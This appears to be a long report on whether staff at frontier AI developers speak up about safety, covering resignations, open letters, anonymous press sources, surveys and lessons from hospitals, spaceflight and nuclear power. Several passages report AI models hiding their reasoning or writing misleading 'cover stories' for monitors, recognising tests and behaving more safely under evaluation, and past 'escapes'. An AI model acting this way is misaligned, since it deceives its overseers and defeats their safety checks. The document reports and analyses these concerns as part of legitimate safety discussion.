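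Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his equity in the company vested, according to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). This makes it hard to accuse him of promoting Anthropic's shares, although he still had equity in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety but was afraid that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. His resignation is therefore evidence that an insider expected safety to be compromised.

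The best-known replies to Coxon's exit came from two senior colleagues who stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed that staff really believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance above 10% within a decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also reports his view that Anthropic "is trying its best" but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads work on overseeing AI there, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Coxon's exit thus prompted two insiders to speak publicly, whereas Hirschman treated exit mostly as a loss of voice.

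Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days. Forlini (2026) complained that it left readers anxious without telling them what to do, although Coxon did ask researchers at the labs to call for different conditions. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and Altman backed the plan. But OpenAI had already paused some training in August, so it is hard to say what Coxon's resignation added.

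David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he oversaw the writing of safety reports for 12 launches and led the drafting of its Preparedness Framework. In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, he announced that he had quit. He blamed the culture rather than defending the company's rules or asking for better ones, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He repeated the criticism to NPR a week later, as Simon (2026) reports in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

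Outsiders don't know whether Robinson had tried to stop a particular launch. He described his former colleagues as smart and hardworking, and wrote that the company was failing to take enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next." OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). In November it published its three-stage review and let in outside evaluators. Some of this was under way before Robinson left, since OpenAI had announced its plan for safety cases five days before his essay appeared.

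### Running an AI lab like a nuclear plant

Robinson argues that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error," and that this approach gets more dangerous as models become more capable. He thinks the mistakes behind the summer's escapes were typical of a place where people work so fast and so flexibly. Because people will always make some mistakes, he wants AI labs to use several layers of safeguards, as nuclear power and aviation do, so that one person's error is not enough to cause a disaster. He also wants labs to adopt those industries' "careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*).

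Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose three safeguards each miss one attack in 20. If they fail independently, only one attack in 8,000 gets past all three. But if one attack in 100 exploits a gap they share, perhaps because the same hurried team forgot the same test on each, at least one attack in 100 gets through, and a fourth safeguard with the same gap wouldn't stop those attacks. This is a good reason to plan slowly as well as add layers.

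According to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, Robinson himself says that the industry has not even defined alignment and that models are getting better at recognizing tests. Nuclear engineers have neither problem. Unlike a reactor, a model might behave more safely when it is being tested, and its good results could then mislead the people responsible for every safety layer at once.

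The biggest change for the engineer with the faulty classifier would be to the schedule. A company that planned like a nuclear operator would leave time for unexpected findings, so reporting a flaw eight days before launch wouldn't automatically mean asking for a delay.

### Whether to leave

In his October 8, 2026 essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged researchers who care about safety to quit. A researcher might follow this advice because even safety work can help a company release stronger models sooner, and because respected safety staff lend the company credibility it may not deserve. Someone who has left can also campaign for regulation without risking a bad performance review.

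The best argument for staying is that some objections work only when current employees raise them. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had voiced concerns, and they had access to the model because they still worked there. If they had quit a month earlier, people who worried less might have done the tests. A public warning from a former employee could hardly have been as specific, and it might have come after the launch.

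Hirschman saw another reason to stay, which is that some organizations do harm that people can't escape by leaving. A customer who gives up on a bad railway no longer has to ride it, but a researcher who quits an AI developer can still be harmed by its models. Hirschman also saw that this reasoning can trap people, because the worse the organization gets, the more they feel they must stay to prevent something even worse. He discussed officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in the US government, where colleagues came to expect their dissent and discount it.

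So the choice depends mostly on *p*, the chance that speaking up changes a decision. If the three strongest objectors on the ten-person team sometimes get a launch delayed, their departure could do a lot of harm, but the company loses little useful criticism if managers always overrule them. A researcher who is paid very well to stay should be a bit suspicious of a high estimate of *p*, and could write down in advance what would prove it wrong.

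### Why a joint letter is safer

Staff can object together instead of resigning or objecting alone. Suppose a company is willing to fire five people over a letter and picks them at random from the signers. If five people sign, all of them lose their jobs, but if 394 sign, each has about a 1.3% chance of being fired. The company may single out the organizers, though, so their risk falls much less. Early signers are also exposed unless the organizers wait to publish until they have plenty of names.

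People also learn from a letter what their colleagues think. On the call before the Challenger launch, people with doubts couldn't tell how many others shared them. An engineer who sees two hundred familiar names on a letter may find it easier to raise a related concern at work.

Seeking many signatures can also weaken a petition. One more signature on a long list changes very little, so people may sign only if doing so involves little effort or risk, and organizers may soften the demands to attract more signers.

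### Two letters, two years apart

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They asked AI companies for four commitments:

1. No agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no financial punishment for such criticism.
2. An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
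3. Freedom to raise concerns with the public too, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
4. No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The only request in *Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, 2026, is that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Its signers did not yet ask anyone to slow down. A copy of the list from the first day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatures, and Willison (2026) reports 1,324 a few days later.

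| | *A Right to Warn* | *Pacing the Frontier* |
|---|---|---|
| Request made to | AI companies | The US government |
| Signers | 13 | 1,134 on the first day |
| Signed by name | 7 (54%) | 867 (76%) |
| Then working at OpenAI | 4, all anonymous | 330, later 394 |
| OpenAI's response | Defended its record | Endorsed the request |

The difference is larger among current employees. Only one of the five who signed in 2024 gave a name, and that person worked at Google DeepMind. In 2026 more than three quarters of signers gave their names, but they were taking much less of a risk because company leaders signed too, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist and head of safety.

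Most staff did not sign the open letter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, cites a count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's signed. The staff totals come from LinkedIn and include people in sales and recruiting, so the share among researchers is probably higher. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, criticized the letter for softening its description of the danger. Mowshowitz largely agrees about the wording but thinks fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded letter.

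Letters about employers' own conduct can also attract many signers. Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

The 2024 signers got part of what they wanted. OpenAI had dropped its non-disparagement clause and set up its hotline shortly before they published, and its public policy and the new laws in California and Europe came later. The signers made no progress at OpenAI on their fourth demand. Platformer (2024), in *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, found few specific allegations in the letter, but noted that confidentiality agreements might explain this.

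The 2026 signers quickly won their employers' support, but giving it required little of the employers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that progress may soon have to slow but that no company can risk slowing down alone. The government has done less, since the voluntary White House accord of September is not the international effort the signers requested.

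### Two dozen unnamed sources

Some insiders will not sign anything, even anonymously, but will talk to a reporter. On November 24, 2026, Axios published Mills's report on fears at OpenAI and Anthropic about their unreleased models. Her sources described a debate over whether to stop releasing the strongest models and keep them for internal use. They also said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

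OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. As Mills reports their responses, neither company denied that the debate is happening.

More than two dozen sources are good evidence that the worry goes beyond one unhappy team, but weak evidence of how common it is. By the LinkedIn count, the two companies have about 16,000 employees, so 24 sources would be 0.15% of staff even if they all worked there. The same article could have appeared whether 1% of staff (160 people) or 60% were this worried.

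Readers also can't tell whether the sources saw the models' behavior themselves or heard about it from the same colleague. If ten of them are repeating one researcher's account of a test, their agreement adds little. Mills may know, but she can't publish enough detail to show it without exposing her sources. Named statements make part of the story more credible. Hubinger had written publicly in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe, which makes it easier to believe that colleagues say similar things in private.

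Talking to a reporter would be a poor way for the engineer with the classifier to stop a launch in eight days. The reporter would need time to confirm the flaw, and an article with enough detail to convince experts could also teach attackers how to exploit it. Anonymous sources are more useful for showing that a company's staff disagree with its public statements, which gives boards, regulators and evaluators a reason to ask the staff directly.

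## How well evidence from other industries fits AI developers

Few people have asked staff at AI developers whether they would report a concern, and most of those who did were promoting a cause. Nearly everything else researchers know about safety objections comes from hospitals, spaceflight, nuclear power and ordinary offices. Some of these findings should apply to AI engineers, but others depend on conditions that AI developers don't share.

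### What AI staff have told outsiders

Based on interviews with current and former insiders at frontier developers, AIWI reported in 2025 that many employees did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One insider knew little about the procedures and added that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly." Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination." Such consequences resemble the slow loss of trust that Milliken and colleagues described in ordinary offices.

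People who agree to talk to a whistleblower group probably trust their employer less than their colleagues do. AIWI also used the interviews in a campaign to get companies to publish their policies, and its founder openly criticizes the industry. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that a company under voluntary rules "shares only what it wants and hides the rest." Still, AIWI conceded that its conversations left a fairly good impression of one developer's system. The interviews may also be out of date, because OpenAI was the only major developer with a public policy when they took place.

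AIWI has also set up an anonymous survey with Coventry University, open to anyone at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. It has a five-minute main part and an optional ten-minute second part. The questions cover what concerns staff could raise, what stops them, how their company evaluates concerns and which channels exist. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results appear to be public yet.

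The survey's results, when they come, will describe only people who chose to take part. If 10% of staff distrust their company's channel and are five times as likely as their colleagues to respond, the survey would put distrust at about 36%. It is also hard to check who took part, because respondents don't have to name their employer. AIWI includes trivia that only insiders should know and looks for odd patterns in how people complete the survey. It says it monitors metadata for this purpose, but the same page promises not to collect any, and nervous engineers might notice the contradiction.

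In a survey by Movchan Agency, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky, Mousicos reports in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (2026). More than half had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% said they feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40% feared losing equity.

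This number is weaker evidence than it looks. It could include someone who doubted a sales claim about accuracy, and "AI workers" could include people who have never seen an unreleased frontier model. The question also covers only people who kept quiet because speaking felt risky, so the survey doesn't measure how many did so because speaking seemed pointless. And 72% of respondents said they would support a pause on AI capabilities, whereas fewer than 10% of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed the July petition, which had more modest demands. Answering a survey is easier than signing a petition, but such a large gap suggests the respondents may not be typical of frontier developers. Movchan also published the results on its own blog and could gain press coverage from alarming figures.

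Even if the 82% figure is accurate, it would not make AI workers unusual, since the share was 85% among the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed in other industries. The fear of losing equity, however, looks more specific to technology companies.

Other evidence is older or less direct. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a government-commissioned report on workers' worries about safety, but people can worry without having tried to object. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI's framework 25% for speak-up culture because the framework guarantees neither anonymity nor protection from retaliation. OpenAI promises both in a separate policy on raising concerns, so the score reflects the contents of one document and is little evidence of what happens to staff who speak up.

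### Three kinds of workplace

The findings from other industries depend on workplace features that affect whether people speak up (voice) or whether anyone acts on what they say (hearing). The table compares these features in broad terms.

| Feature | Hospitals | Spaceflight and nuclear power | Frontier AI developers | Likely effect at AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm visible soon | Often within hours or days | Immediately in a crash, but disasters are rare | Sometimes, but misuse may stay hidden | Less hearing |
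| Agreed standard of readiness | Doses and protocols | Design limits and launch rules, with gaps | Mostly each company's own framework | Less hearing |
| Professional license | Doctors and nurses | Some engineers | None required | Less voice |
| Outside regulator | Yes | Strong for reactors, weaker for NASA | New, and strongest in Europe | Less hearing |
| Ease of changing jobs | Often good | Varies | Very good for top researchers | More voice and hearing for a few |
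| Shares that gain from launches | Rare | Some contractors | Common | Probably less voice |
| Secrecy | Mostly about patients | Military and commercial | Extensive | Less of both |
| Rivalry | Usually weak | Contractors compete for work | Intense | Less hearing |

Nobody has measured these effects by comparing the three kinds of workplace, so the last column is inference, though some of it is supported by evidence from inside AI companies.

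A license gives a nurse duties that the employer can't cancel, and a nurse who hides a danger may lose that license. Both the duties and the risk add to *D*, the value of having spoken up regardless of what happens next. AI engineers don't need a license, so they must rely on their own sense of duty, though they also have no licensing board that could end their careers for speaking up.

A regulator gives objectors an authority to cite other than their boss, and formal rules inside a company can provide some of the same support. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), an interview study of AI ethics staff, found that formal release processes gave ethics teams more power in negotiations with product teams. A legally required process should give them even more, because managers can't drop it when it becomes inconvenient. But the law may not cover the danger an engineer fears. Iskander Haykel, a policy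 analyst quoted in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, doubts that protections for public health warnings would clearly cover a danger such as AI persuasion.

The evidence on job mobility mostly concerns elite researchers. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for talent has given them great leverage and pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Staff say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to supporting some of it, and the company's president dropped a $25 million political donation after researchers criticized the group that would have received it. These successes concerned public policy, and executives also had political reasons to change course, so they don't show that a researcher can delay a launch.

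An ordinary engineer may have both good job prospects and a lot to lose. In the earlier example, *C*, the personal harm to the engineer, was 20, and the engineer needed a 20% chance of changing the decision. If rivals would hire the engineer tomorrow, *C* might fall to 5, and a 5% chance would be enough. If dismissal also meant losing a fortune in unvested shares, *C* might be 60, and the engineer would need a 60% chance. Fear of a blacklist would also raise *C*, since only a handful of companies train frontier models.

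Shares can also turn colleagues against an objector. Suppose an engineer and 2,000 colleagues each hold $2 million in shares, and a delay lowers the price by 1%. The engineer loses $20,000, which is small compared with what they would lose by being fired, but the colleagues together lose $40 million. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which employees acted dishonestly as a group when they shared a reward, and suggests that launches or a rising company value could be such rewards. That suggestion is based on other industries, not on measurements at AI developers. Shareholders also lose money in a disaster, so shares give staff some reason to object too.

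Secrecy is partly contractual. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reports that Google DeepMind staff in London are increasingly frustrated by legally binding confidentiality rules. Inside OpenAI, by contrast, staff may request a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material.

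Secrecy between companies may do more to keep concerns from being heard. A pilot's report of a confusing runway sign can help other airlines, but AI developers have no similar system for sharing staff concerns. According to Koch, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. If OpenAI had disclosed that incident sooner, an engineer at another company who was worried about containment could have cited it weeks earlier.

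Legal liability is another reason to keep quiet, since a record that a company knew about a danger and did nothing may later help prove negligence. Hospitals and aircraft makers have the same problem. It is worse when the company's lawyers also run the reporting channel, which Transformer reported in 2025 was the case at OpenAI.

Managers at AI developers can answer a safety objection by pointing to their competitors. Homewood and colleagues point out that some developers, including Meta and OpenAI, define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have already released. A launch lead could agree that the classifier has a flaw but reply that attackers can get the same help elsewhere. That may be true, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

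The evidence on formal dissent channels comes from public bodies, namely the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, NASA and England's health service. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that public employees generally have stronger whistleblower protection than private-sector employees. Staff at a private AI developer would probably be more afraid to use the same channel.

### When nobody can point to the right dose

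In Edmondson's story of the heart patient, anyone who read the label on the bag could see in seconds that it held lidocaine instead of heparin. A nurse might still have been too nervous to speak up, but a colleague who checked the bag could hardly have called the problem hypothetical.

The engineer with the classifier can do half of this. The launch lead can watch the classifier fail in a live session, but neither of them can look up how many failures are too many or how much harm would follow. A researcher who suspects that a model behaves well only because it recognizes tests has even less to show, because testing the model may change how it behaves, whereas checking a bag of lidocaine or heparin doesn't change the drug inside. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully."

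Later events may not settle the argument either. Suppose one researcher says each launch has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and a colleague says 0.01%. Fifty launches then pass without a disaster. The chance of that was 60.5% if the first researcher is right and 99.5% if the colleague is. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right should still give the first researcher a 38% chance of being right, though most managers would have stopped listening to that researcher long before the fiftieth launch.

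Ten AI ethics staff interviewed for *Minimum Viable Ethics* described product leaders who saw their concerns as hypothetical and disconnected from a product's concrete effects. The staff themselves found the risks speculative and hard to quantify. One of Widder and colleagues' interviewees felt that a concern had to be "significant enough" before she could start a conversation about it. Those interviews were mostly about ethical harms, but a rare catastrophe should be even harder to make concrete, because nobody can point to an earlier victim.

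People in other industries also raise concerns before they can prove a danger, so the contrast with AI development is easy to exaggerate. Many hospitals let nurses call an emergency team because a patient worries them, even before any measurement is alarming. Boisjoly could not say at what temperature an O-ring would fail. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer who objected over debris feared a blockage during an accident that might never happen. Spaceflight and nuclear power therefore resemble AI development more closely than a hospital ward does, although their engineers understand the physics of seals and pumps much better than anyone understands how a large model works.

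A developer can also set some of the missing standard for itself. Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing vague promises in safety frameworks with "if-then" commitments. A company could decide months ahead that a model will not launch if more than 5% of split-up attacks get past its safeguards. The engineer could then point to something like a right dose. The figure would be somewhat arbitrary, but the company would have chosen it before a launch date was at stake.

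Thresholds set in advance work only for failures that someone has thought of. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) points out that staff at AI developers may discover new risks by chance. For those risks, the company still has to listen to people who can't prove their point.

### What should carry over

The findings about why people stay silent should mostly apply to AI developers, because those findings concern relationships with bosses and colleagues more than the kind of danger. Beri and Baker found that fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act were each present in between 40% and 80% of the whistleblower cases they studied. The whistleblowers all eventually spoke up, so the figures don't measure how many others stayed silent, but the same obstacles appeared in very different workplaces.

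The labels people fear vary by workplace. Milliken and colleagues' interviewees did not want to be called troublemakers. In an interview summarized by Qureshi, an observer of Silicon Valley says the lowest-status label there is "doomer", meaning a pessimist who distrusts technology. That is one person's impression, but an engineer who warns of a rare catastrophe is an obvious target for the label.

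People's tendency to leave a problem unreported when others know about it should carry over to AI developers too. An engineer can assume that a colleague will report a failed test, whether the test is of a circuit board or a classifier. The effect may even be stronger when the danger is vague, because people who aren't sure they have seen a problem can more easily leave it to someone else, but nobody has tested that at an AI developer.

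Effect sizes are much less likely to transfer. A friendly launch lead should still get more objections than a hostile one, but there is no reason to expect the gap to be as wide as it was among the surgical students, who had little doubt that the order was wrong. The anesthesiologists were less certain, so they are probably a better comparison for AI engineers. Retaliation rates from England's hospitals or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shouldn't transfer at all, because they depend on local law, pay and record-keeping.

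Channels that work by establishing whether an objection is correct will also be somewhat less useful at AI developers. Nuclear engineers can calculate whether debris would block a pump and test the result, but AI researchers have no accepted test for whether a model is hiding something. A panel of AI researchers can still check whether managers considered the objection and whether their reasons make sense. Its verdict on the danger deserves less confidence, and giving the panel six months instead of two weeks would not necessarily help.

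A company that copies another industry's procedures can't count on getting the same results. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on lessons from past disasters, argues that safety cultures grow out of how people in an organization work together, and that adopting parts of them won't predictably reduce risk. It also describes how some engineering teams deliberately include critics and "pathological thinkers", who concentrate on the worst that could happen. This practice seems well suited to fears that can't be judged against a clear standard.

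Cuellar's experiment gives some reason to think that making safety warnings part of an engineer's job could help, because people found bad news more relevant when reporting it was part of the messenger's job. If a developer paid an engineer to imagine how attackers might get around a classifier, a launch lead would have asked for the warning in advance, and colleagues would find it harder to dismiss the engineer as a doomer.
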